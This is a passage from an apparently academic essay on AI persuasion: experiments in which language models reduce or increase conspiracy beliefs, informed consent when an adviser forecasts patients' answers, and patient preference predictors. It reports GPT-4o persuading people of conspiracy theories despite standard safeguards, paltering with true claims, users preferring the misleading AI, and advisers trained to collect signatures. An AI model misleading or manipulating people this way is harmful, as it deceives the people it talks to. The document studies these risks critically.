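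The table shows the average fall in belief. The last column shows that fall divided by the typical spread of people's ratings, which makes the result easier to compare with other studies.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 | 0.54 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | 0.46 |
| Participants are told that it is a debate | 11.9 | 0.59 |
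| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.57 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 0.65 |
| The sentence people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 | 0.66 |
| People rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| The AI has instructions not to use facts or arguments | 3.8 | 0.22 |

Only the last version, without facts and arguments, differed clearly from the original. The AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and the rescue workers. These conversations contained less than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

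A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether reducing belief required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%.

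Friendliness seems to matter little. The AI instructed to inform made much less effort to build rapport, but people changed their minds about as much. When participants explained in their own words what had persuaded them, they mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims.

Short replies also worked in *Just the Facts*, though the AI still wrote 588 words and made about 18 factual claims in these "short" conversations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when they limited its length and pace, because an AI held to a debater's pace made only about 12 claims.

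Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure with 955 participants in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Belief in conspiracies fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the AI also reduced belief in other questionable ideas.

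The first experiment in *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect. Telling people about the AI's aim might have made no difference, or it might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 of the 11 points. The experiment supports the claim that disclosure doesn't eliminate the effect, but it can't rule out that disclosure weakens it.

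The instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and counterarguments. So the experiment shows that people respond to a detailed, factual case, but not that the facts have to be true, because no version of the AI was told to make a detailed case from false claims.

### Persuading people to believe conspiracies

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also increase conspiracy beliefs. Their 2,724 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. All three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

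| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate claims | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference, because the standard model argued for a theory just as readily. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so they don't show how often newer models would comply.

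The AI persuaded many people that a conspiracy theory might be partly true, but it was better at getting people to abandon one. The averages don't show this difference. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while 8% of those who heard the case in favour moved that far towards belief.

After the conversation, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them. They then talked to another AI, which had read the whole conversation and was instructed to correct each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 14.6 points, to about 3 points below its starting level.

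So people can recover from this kind of persuasion, at least straight away. But few people who are misled outside an experiment get a correction minutes later from someone who has read the whole conversation. We also don't know how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction, since the researchers rightly didn't leave them uncorrected for two months.

When instructed to use only accurate claims, the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Sometimes it started to make the case but ended up arguing the opposite as it listed accurate facts, and people who had these conversations came to believe the theory much less. In the remaining conversations, it argued for the theory, and the paper's averages imply that it raised belief by about 8 points. This is a smaller effect than without the instruction, but still substantial for an AI told to be accurate.

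When the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, an automated fact-checker gave its claims an average of 90 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 91 when it argued against one. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for a theory raised belief in all three experiments, by 8 to 13 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. An AI can do this by stressing suspicious facts, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so that they seem to support a third.

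The example of the prosecutor who designs investigations to win convictions shows that, in theory, someone can mislead with the truth. Here, a language model misled real people with true statements, without a forecast of how each person would respond. An adviser with such forecasts could presumably choose facts that are better at making each person suspicious, although nobody has tested that on conspiracy theories.

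### Whether the dialogues manipulate people

The AI that argued against conspiracy theories doesn't seem to have bypassed people's reasoning, since most of the effect disappeared when it stopped giving reasons. It also does fairly well if manipulation is understood as trickery, because a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the 2024 conversations as true and the other as misleading.

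The AI that argued for conspiracy theories also gave people claims to think about, and when it was instructed to be accurate, most of those claims were true. Under the trickery account, we can still condemn it because it led people towards beliefs that the full evidence doesn't support. But to do so, we have to know what the full evidence supports, and we can't learn that from a transcript that contains only accurate claims and polite replies.

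On Klenk's account, whether someone is manipulating us depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains how they influence us. The AI in the 2024 experiments had instructions to persuade people effectively, so it may have been manipulating them. One version in *Just the Facts* had instructions to inform people instead, so it probably was not. This difference is odd, because the two gave people a similar amount of factual argument and changed their minds by about the same amount.

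Klenk could reply that we should look at the researchers' purpose rather than the AI's instructions. The researchers wanted to correct false beliefs, and they used evidence because they expected it to work. That seems reasonable, but it means the same instruction to persuade could be manipulative when one organisation writes it and not when another does.

### How they do on disclosure and approval

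Participants in the original procedure knew that they were talking to an AI, but *Just the Facts* says that the researchers had described it as neutral and hadn't mentioned its instructions to change people's minds. *Just the Facts* later removed this problem by telling one group the aim in advance, and the AI still reduced their belief by 9 points. The dialogues therefore pass the stricter form of the test, which requires that an influence still work once people know about it.

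However, "the AI will try to change your mind" is a mild disclosure. It would be more revealing to tell people that the same model can argue for their theory about as well as against it, and that the researchers picked the side. Some people might reasonably discount its arguments after hearing that. The results with a supposed human expert are a further reason for caution, because an operator can get the same effect while hiding that the system is an AI. Even if disclosure wouldn't reduce the influence, that gives operators no reason to disclose.

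We don't know whether an AI that argued for conspiracy theories would pass, because nobody told those participants its aim beforehand. Their belief fell sharply after they learned that the AI had misled them and were given a detailed rebuttal. That drop might suggest that the AI would fail, but the new arguments in the rebuttal could account for all of it.

The approval test does badly here. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people gave the AI higher marks when it argued for a theory:

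| Participants' ratings | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Increase in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

They also thought the two were about equally unbiased. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users which they preferred would have picked the one that misled them. The researchers suggest that people liked it partly because it agreed with something they already half believed, which resembles the sycophancy that training on users' ratings can encourage.

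All these ratings came before the correction, so they don't show what people thought after reflecting on what had happened. That is a good argument for Tarsney's version of the test, which depends on what people would endorse after seeing the available information and having time to think. Under his version, the arguments against most of these theories would probably pass and the arguments for them would fail. But this is only because the evidence is clearly against most well-known conspiracy theories.

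The two-month follow-up is some evidence of reflective endorsement. In that time people could look things up, talk to friends who shared their theory, and remember what had first convinced them, and on average they didn't go back to it. But they reported only whether they believed the theory. Someone can accept a conclusion for months and still resent how they were persuaded, or accept it because they never thought about it again.

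### Whether the influence depends on the truth

A better test might be whether the AI persuades people more easily of true things than of false ones. If a model can move belief by 12 points in either direction on request, listeners have very little reason to think its side is right, because it would be about as persuasive if its side were wrong. Requiring the AI to be accurate helps, since it then moved people much further when it argued against the conspiracy theories than when it argued for them.

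The 2024 experiments included a small check of the same kind. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI was also instructed to talk these participants out of their belief, but it didn't significantly reduce it, and the effect differed significantly from that for other theories. This fits the idea that the AI's success depends on the evidence supporting its case. But so few people named a true conspiracy that the estimated effect on their belief ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

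Repeating this with many more true conspiracies, and with people who wrongly doubt them, could show whether an AI instructed to persuade can also talk people out of the truth. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories suggest that it often could, unless it was also instructed to be accurate.

For now, the effect of these dialogues depends on who operates the AI. The researchers chose which way the AI would persuade people and, in the experiments with the best results, either wanted accurate beliefs or required accurate claims. An operator with other aims could remove that requirement by deleting one sentence from the AI's instructions. A user who sees only the conversation may not be able to tell that this has happened, since people found the misleading AI no more biased than the other one.

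### Reported beliefs and unchecked claims

All these results rely on self-reported beliefs, and participants can often guess what answer researchers hope for. Some of the effect on people who argued with an openly persuasive AI could therefore be politeness. But politeness doesn't explain the two-month result well, or why the effect was so much smaller when the AI told stories instead of giving evidence.

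The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, but didn't observe what they actually did. After the 2024 conversations, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. They weren't significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, but few had wanted to join one beforehand.

Participants named their own theories, which makes the results more general than if everyone had discussed the same one. But the researchers chose conspiracy theories as the subject and decided which direction of belief change counted as success. For most well-known theories, people have spent decades collecting evidence against them, and a language model can find the piece that answers a particular doubt. The model might do much worse on a subject where the evidence is thin or experts disagree.

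Participants also had little chance to check the claims they read. The ordinary conversations in the first *Just the Facts* experiment contained about 26 factual claims each, and people rated their belief again immediately afterwards. Someone who reads that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod holding it out can see at once why this matters to the theory that the landing was faked, but she still has to take the AI's word that the rod existed.

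Some evidence suggests that people do rely on the AI's word. The effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because belief still fell by more than 10 points among people with low trust. But even people who were wary of AI in general could have been persuaded by its claims without checking them.

Relying on an informed source, such as an encyclopedia, is usually sensible, but it makes the dialogues only partly rational persuasion in the strict sense. Participants could assess whether the reasons supported the conclusion, and they could in principle have looked up the facts. However, they were protected from being misled mostly by the AI's accuracy rather than by anything they did. When the model without safeguards argued for conspiracy theories, about a fifth of its claims were seriously inaccurate, and people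 still rated its arguments as strong.

Influence is also unusually easy to judge when the subject is a conspiracy theory, because conspiracy theories make claims about what happened. Suppose our patient refuses the operation because she thinks the hospital invents its survival figures. If an adviser showed her how an outside body collects them and she changed her mind, the adviser would have corrected a mistake. But suppose she knows the figures and refuses because she would rather spend the summer in her garden than risk dying in surgery. She has made no factual error, so a 20% fall in her reluctance would not by itself be a success.

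## Informed consent when the adviser can forecast the answer

A hospital needs a patient's informed consent to operate, and a woman who would rather spend the summer in her garden than risk surgery is entitled to refuse. This requirement protects her only if meeting the usual standards for consent ensures that the decision is her own. A hospital with an adviser that can forecast patients' answers could meet nearly all of those standards with every patient and still largely control how many agree.

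### What each element of consent leaves open

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divide informed consent into competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation of a plan, understanding, decision and authorisation. Shorter lists leave out the recommendation and treat the decision as part of the authorisation. In their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp require the authorisation itself to be autonomous, so a signature isn't enough if the patient doesn't understand what she is allowing. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise holds that competence and voluntariness don't suffice without understanding.

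Suppose the hospital gives every patient the same thorough leaflet, which covers the death rate, the painful recovery and the alternative drug treatment, and a nurse checks that each patient understands it. The adviser chooses only the covering letter, which is m₁, m₂ or m₃. The leaflet makes the letter matter less, so the forecast chance of acceptance is now 50% after m₁ and 65% after m₃.

| Element | Does the hospital meet it whichever letter it sends? | What the adviser can still choose |
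|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, because no letter affects her ability to decide | When to approach her |
| Disclosure | Yes, because every patient gets the leaflet | Order and emphasis |
| Understanding | Yes, if she can explain the risks and alternatives | Which facts she thinks about most |
| Voluntariness | Disputed | Any influence that falls short of control |
| Authorisation | Yes, because she knows what she is signing | When to ask for the signature |

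At least 15 patients in 100 would agree to the operation after m₃ but refuse it after m₁. The only possible ground for rejecting their consent is that it was not voluntary.

Bioethicists sometimes say that an offer undermines voluntariness if it is so alluring that it clouds judgement, as a large cash payment for a kidney might. They call this undue inducement. Message m₃ offers the patient nothing she wouldn't get anyway, but it could fix her attention on the benefits in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have examined undue inducement think such offers stop people reasoning properly less often than ethics committees fear. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argue that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly reduces someone's options. The letter about gardens takes away none of the patient's options, so on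 their view her consent is voluntary.

### Framing experiments

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982) provides the best-known evidence that wording affects medical choices. The study asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would die, and others how many would survive. Out of 100 people, 10 died during surgical treatment and none during radiation, but after five years 66 of the surgical patients had died, compared with 78 of the radiation patients. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive when they read about survival.

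Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, found a much larger effect among 150 Italian students and suspected that bad arithmetic caused it. The mortality version gives running totals for surgery of 10 deaths during treatment, 32 by one year and 66 by five years. Some students added these together and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a second experiment, half of the 180 students read a version that instead gave the additional deaths in each period ("22 more", then "34 more").

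| Experiment | Wording | Chose surgery after survival figures | Chose surgery after death figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues | Running totals | 75% | 58% |
| Macchi and Zulato, first experiment | Running totals | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second experiment | Running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second experiment | Additional deaths | 73.3% | 71.1% |

The clearer wording nearly eliminated the difference. In a third experiment, 52% of people who read the running totals of deaths thought the figures were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the additional deaths. However, the second experiment had only about 45 students per version, so it can't rule out a remaining effect as large as the 17 points that McNeil and colleagues found.

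This matters for our patient because m₁ and m₂ each contain a single figure, so there is nothing to add up. The classic result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for a gap between those two letters. Research on other choices, however, suggests that framing doesn't depend entirely on confusion. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to differences in how options were described. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 Americans and found that some of the effect remained even with complete descriptions.

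### What the law requires doctors to disclose

Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would want to know. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court rejected the first and combined the other two.

Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and she worried that her baby was too big for her to deliver. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she expected that most women told of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities after 12 minutes with little or no oxygen.

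The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of going blind in the other.

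A hospital that forecasts its patients' reactions may have to tell them more. Suppose an operation sometimes leaves people unable to kneel. Many patients might not care, but the hospital's AI adviser has read what one patient writes about her garden and forecasts that she would be much less likely to accept the operation if she knew about this risk. The hospital then has good reason to think the risk matters to her. If it uses the forecast to decide what to leave out, it can't also claim that it didn't know she would mind.

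The forecast could also help a patient in court. The lower courts had found that a warning would not have changed Montgomery's choice. The UK Supreme Court overturned that finding, relying heavily on the obstetrician's own evidence that her patient would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean. A table of forecasts would be similar evidence in numerical form.

The judgment protects her less against the hospital's choice of covering letter. The judges said that doctors must make information comprehensible and can't meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature. But they let doctors decide how best to explain a risk. If the leaflet covers every material risk and alternative, the hospital could probably send any of the three letters, on whichever day she was most likely to agree, without breaching this duty.

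### When manipulation makes consent invalid

Assume that m₃ does manipulate the patient. The simplest view, that any manipulation makes consent invalid, has harsh results. If a woman had already decided on surgery when she received a manipulative letter, and the letter had no effect on her, the hospital would still have to treat her as if she had never agreed.

It seems more reasonable to say that manipulation invalidates consent only when it changes the decision. Forecasts make this unusually easy to check. When the hospital sends only a letter, it can expect 80 of 100 patients to sign after m₃ and 45 after m₁. As before, at least 35 of the 80 signatures depend on the letter. At most 55 do, because at least 25 patients (80 + 45 − 100) would sign whichever of the two they received. Between 44% and 69% of the consents given after m₃ would therefore be invalid. If the forecasts were 98% for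 m₃ and 2% for m₁, nearly all of them would be invalid.

Unless the forecasts are close to certainty, they don't identify which patients would have refused. They also depend on which letter the hospital chooses to compare with m₃. If 80% of patients would accept after reading that other letter, the hospital can say that its choice probably made no difference. The judgment in *Montgomery* suggests a fairer baseline. To work out what Mrs Montgomery would have chosen, the judges imagined a dispassionate discussion in which nobody pressed her to follow her doctor's recommendation.

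An adviser could exploit the condition even with a fair baseline if people applied it to one influence at a time. Suppose a hospital sends a patient a flattering letter and a week of nightly reminders, and either would be enough to make her sign. Without the letter, the reminders would still have made her sign, and vice versa, so neither changed her decision when considered separately. We have to ask what she would have done without any of the manipulation.

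Another condition for invalidating consent is that the manipulation concerns something the patient would treat as decisive. If m₃ distracts her from a risk of being unable to kneel, and she would refuse any operation that carried that risk, her consent is invalid. But hardly anyone would say, "I'll have the operation only if you describe it by its survival rate." On this view, the wording of m₂ doesn't invalidate anyone's consent, even if it changes 15 decisions in 100.

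This condition respects the patient's own view of what matters, but it excuses the influences she would be least able to explain. It can also conflict with the forecasts. She might say she would never accept an operation from a hospital that profited from it, while the adviser forecasts that she would sign anyway. The hospital shouldn't be able to use that forecast to dismiss what she said, because people can set conditions on their consent without proving they would stick to them under pressure.

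Consent can be valid even if something wrong was done to obtain it. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale quoted a textbook's distinction between giving enough information for consent and giving enough to avoid negligence. A similar distinction could apply to mild manipulation. The hospital may owe the patient an apology or compensation for m₃ even if her consent to the operation was valid. Operating on her without any consent would be a much more serious wrong.

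### Language models that help obtain consent

Surgeons already delegate much of the consent process, often to junior doctors who lack the time or knowledge to do it well. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2024) argues that delegating it to a language model instead could give patients better access to information and would be ethical in at least some circumstances. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) examines the same idea for clinical trials.

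The public seems fairly willing to accept consent obtained by an AI. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) studied attitudes to AI in surgical consent. In survey results that Allen has presented, 95.6% of participants considered consent valid when a junior doctor obtained it, and 80.6% when Consent-GPT did. But accepting an AI that explains surgery doesn't imply accepting one that chooses its explanation by forecasting the patient's answer.

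*Consent-GPT* concentrates on accuracy, trust, privacy, responsibility and the risk that patients will click through without reading. A system could do well on all of these and still steer people. It would have many more chances to do so than an adviser that sends one letter, because it could choose every reply in a long conversation.

Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such a system should assess the patient's individual risk as well as draw on clinical guidelines. This assessment is also a forecast, but it concerns how the operation will affect her, which she needs to know to decide. A forecast of whether she will say yes is mainly useful to someone who wants a particular answer.

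### Both frames, explaining back and separation

The simplest remedy is to tell the patient both that 10 of 100 patients die and that 90 survive. This would remove the choice between m₁ and m₂, but not the sentence about gardens, and one figure would still have to come first. The amount of data shown can also affect the decision. In *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, Mazur and Hickam (1990) controlled for framing and found that patients' and physicians' preferences still shifted when they saw survival data for more points in time. An adviser required to give both frames could still decide how many years of figures to show.

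A doctor can also ask patients to explain the operation in their own words. This would catch the mistake that Macchi and Zulato found, because a patient who thinks 108 in 100 people die would soon reveal it. It would also change the adviser's incentives. Suppose that only patients who can state the death rate may sign, and that understanding doesn't affect acceptance. The table uses the earlier forecasts of understanding.

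| Message | Accepts | Can state the death rate | Accepts and may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |
| m₂ | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| m₃ | 80% | 50% | 40% |

An adviser trained to collect signatures would now send m₂ instead of m₃. More patients would understand the risk, but the adviser would still be choosing the letter to get the most signatures. If a nurse explained the figures again to everyone who failed, most people would eventually pass, and m₃ would again be the adviser's best choice.

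Separating the adviser from anyone who gains when the patient consents removes the motive to push for consent. An outside body could run the adviser, without being paid for operations or training it to obtain signatures. How the adviser is trained matters at least as much as how the body is paid, since a system rewarded for signatures will pursue them whoever owns it. But *Montgomery* shows why separation isn't sufficient. The obstetrician doesn't appear to have gained anything by keeping quiet. She thought caesareans were bad for mothers, and Lady Hale suspected that this was partly a moral judgement about natural birth. An independent adviser could have equally firm views about what patients ought to choose.

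### Agreeing in advance to be influenced

The hospital could instead ask patients beforehand what kinds of influence they accept. One might write, "Use my interests to explain things, but don't choose which letter to send me based on how likely it is to make me agree." Another might want to be talked into surgery because she knows she will lose her nerve.

Bioethicists usually object to patients giving general consent to whatever a doctor thinks best, but they more readily accept permission that the patient can withdraw at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who asks to be spared the details unless she later requests them. Permission to influence her could work the same way, provided the hospital told her how strong the influence was, including the forecasts for letters like m₃. She would still have to consent to the operation itself.

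One objection is that the hospital can steer this earlier consent too. Suppose 40 patients in 100 would permit persuasive letters after reading a plain description of the policy, but 60 would after reading the description that the adviser forecasts will work best. At least 20 of those 60 permit the letters only because of how the hospital described the policy. If the letters affect these patients as they affect everyone else, at least seven of the 20 will have an operation that they would have refused after m₁. Asking patients to choose the description in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the adviser could steer that choice as well.

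The objection has force because someone selects each step for the answer it will produce, not because consent must come before all influence. No consent anyone has ever given would meet that standard. The hospital can prevent such selection at the first step by using one fixed description for everybody, written by people outside the hospital without forecasts of who will agree. The description will still have some effect on patients, but nobody will have chosen it to make a particular patient agree.

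Asking people while they are well and have time to think would also help, as would treating silence as a refusal. A patient who never answers would get the leaflet and a standard letter. Anyone who wants to persuade her would need her agreement first, though some frightened patients may miss out on encouragement they would have welcomed.

The adviser could still discourage a patient from withdrawing her permission, perhaps by sending an especially kind letter whenever it forecasts that she is having doubts. The outside body could therefore send everyone the same reminder on a fixed date, with a form for changing their minds that doesn't go through the adviser.

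## Acting on a prediction that someone would consent

All these safeguards assume that the hospital will eventually ask the patient and that she can answer. Many patients can't, so doctors and families already act on guesses about what the patient would say. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Lack of oxygen damages her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

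The usual standard in such cases is *substituted judgment*, which means the family should choose what the patient would choose if she could. This requires predicting her choice, so it matters how well families predict and whether a computer could do better.

### How often families are right

Researchers usually test surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, with imaginary cases. They might ask a competent patient whether she would want a ventilator after a severe stroke, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and summarised the results in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than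 next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a newer review of studies that involve cognitive impairment, gives a similar figure, a median of 71%. It offers slightly more reason to think discussion helps, since it includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences were substantially more accurate.

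These percentages can make surrogates look better at predicting than they are. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a stroke patient could have either a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates correctly predicted the answers of 192 out of 200 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger could have scored 97.5% by always predicting yes. Over all four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but they never scored above 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

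### Predicting from other patients or from the patient's own words

A *patient preference predictor* (PPP) would use data on similar people to infer what an incapacitated patient would choose. Its designers would survey a large sample of the public about the treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age and gender. For S, the PPP would estimate what most young women with her background would say about artificial feeding.

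Shalowitz and his co-authors tested a very crude version. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. This rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases. The scenarios were easier than average, which probably explains why the surrogates did better than their 68% average. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no measurable advantage over it.

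The *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4) that Earp and colleagues propose would instead learn from the patient herself. It would work roughly as follows:

1. With her permission, or her surrogate's if she can no longer give it, engineers collect her emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. She might also have played a game that made her trade, for example, a longer life against less pain.
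2. They fine-tune a language model on this material, and can run the medical parts through the training more often to give them more weight.
3. When she can't decide for herself, her doctors ask the model which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family to be involved, and how strong and certain those preferences are.

Nobody has finished building and testing a full P4, but simpler systems offer some evidence. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data that hospitals keep, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best model scored 70.6%.

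Language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a cancer patient's answers to 28 questions. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of the patient's other answers. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team had it predict which of two donated kidneys a patient would choose. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80% after seeing five.

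However, these cancer and kidney patients were simulated. The researchers generated their answers from real patients' responses, using a statistical model in the kidney study. Simulated patients may choose more consistently than real people. GPT-4 is also an old model, so newer ones may predict better. A more serious limitation is that each system learned from survey data or from earlier choices of the same kind. A P4 might have to work out someone's view of artificial feeding from emails about work and holidays, which could be much harder.

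### Whether predictions use the right kind of evidence

Some critics would object to a PPP even if it were very accurate. The philosopher Stephen John argues that decisions for patients should rest on reasons the patients themselves would have accepted. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares a PPP to a judge who bases a sentence partly on the reoffending rate of the offender's race, because both ignore what makes this particular person likely to act or choose as predicted.

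Defenders reply that this objection confuses evidence with reasons. Suppose people who grew up in farming villages are less likely to want ventilators. A predictor could use S's village as a clue to what she wants, just as a doctor uses a rash as a clue to an infection, without treating the village as a reason to let her die. Her doctors would still be trying to give her what she wanted, whatever her reasons for wanting it. This seems a good reply unless the patient objected to the method. If S had told her family not to let software guess for her, they should take that wish seriously even if the software would guess more accurately than they would.

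A P4 partly avoids the objection by using the patient's own words, but Sharadin doubts that it would work. Language models learn to predict the next word, and he sees no reason why that should make them good at predicting medical choices. Weather models are also built for prediction, but they can't predict whether a patient would want a ventilator. Small changes in the wording or politeness of a question can also change a language model's answer. S's doctors couldn't rely on a P4 if it predicted that she would want feeding continued when they said "please" and stopped when they didn't.

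In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that researchers can test different wordings, and that human surrogates are sensitive to framing too. They quote another commentator's advice to build the systems and find out. Testing is reasonable, but nobody can check a prediction about S by asking her. Researchers can only compare a P4's predictions with what competent people say about imaginary cases, or with what patients said shortly before they lost the ability to decide. Asking a patient who recovers is not a reliable check either, because she may have changed her mind as a result of the illness.

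Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people easier to predict. It can't do this to S, because S no longer forms preferences about treatment. The danger arises if the same system talks to patients about their wishes while they are well.

Other critics say that a digital copy would only repeat a patient's preferences, without holding them or understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 doesn't need to understand why a patient would refuse treatment to tell his family that he would. It could also point to evidence, such as an email that a patient called John once wrote to a friend whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke, saying that he himself would never want doctors to keep him alive in that state. John's family could then judge how much the email matters.

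### Finding what the patient said

If John's family has the email, they may not also need a prediction. Marchegiani (2026) develops this point into a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

If Alice had recently written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life, her family wouldn't need a P4 and should read the message instead. They could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which fine-tuning tends to obscure. If she had never written anything relevant, the model would rely on patterns from its general training. It would then effectively be a PPP, and a misleading one, because its answer might sound just like Alice.

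Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent years in a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She had recently confided her doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. A P4 would probably base its prediction on what she told her family, because she said it more often, and miss the more honest statements she made to her friend.

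She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's messages for passages related to the decision and quote them, both for and against, with dates and links to the originals. Alice's doctors and family would decide what the passages meant.

Quoting the patient has a clear advantage, since everyone can see when there is little to quote. But the dilemma leaves out the possibility that hundreds of small remarks about pain, independence and hospitals together reveal a preference that no single message states. Researchers could test whether a language model can detect such a preference.

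The retriever also leaves the interpretation to families, whose poor predictions were the original problem. Its selection of evidence isn't neutral either. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life support, although many donors would want doctors to try everything first. A search through private messages could also expose unrelated secrets, such as an affair, and Marchegiani acknowledges that this risk is greater for her system than for a P4.

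Families may not want a computer to make the decision. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals would use its predictions to deny patients expensive care. The other five surrogates said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

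### Approving a prediction in advance

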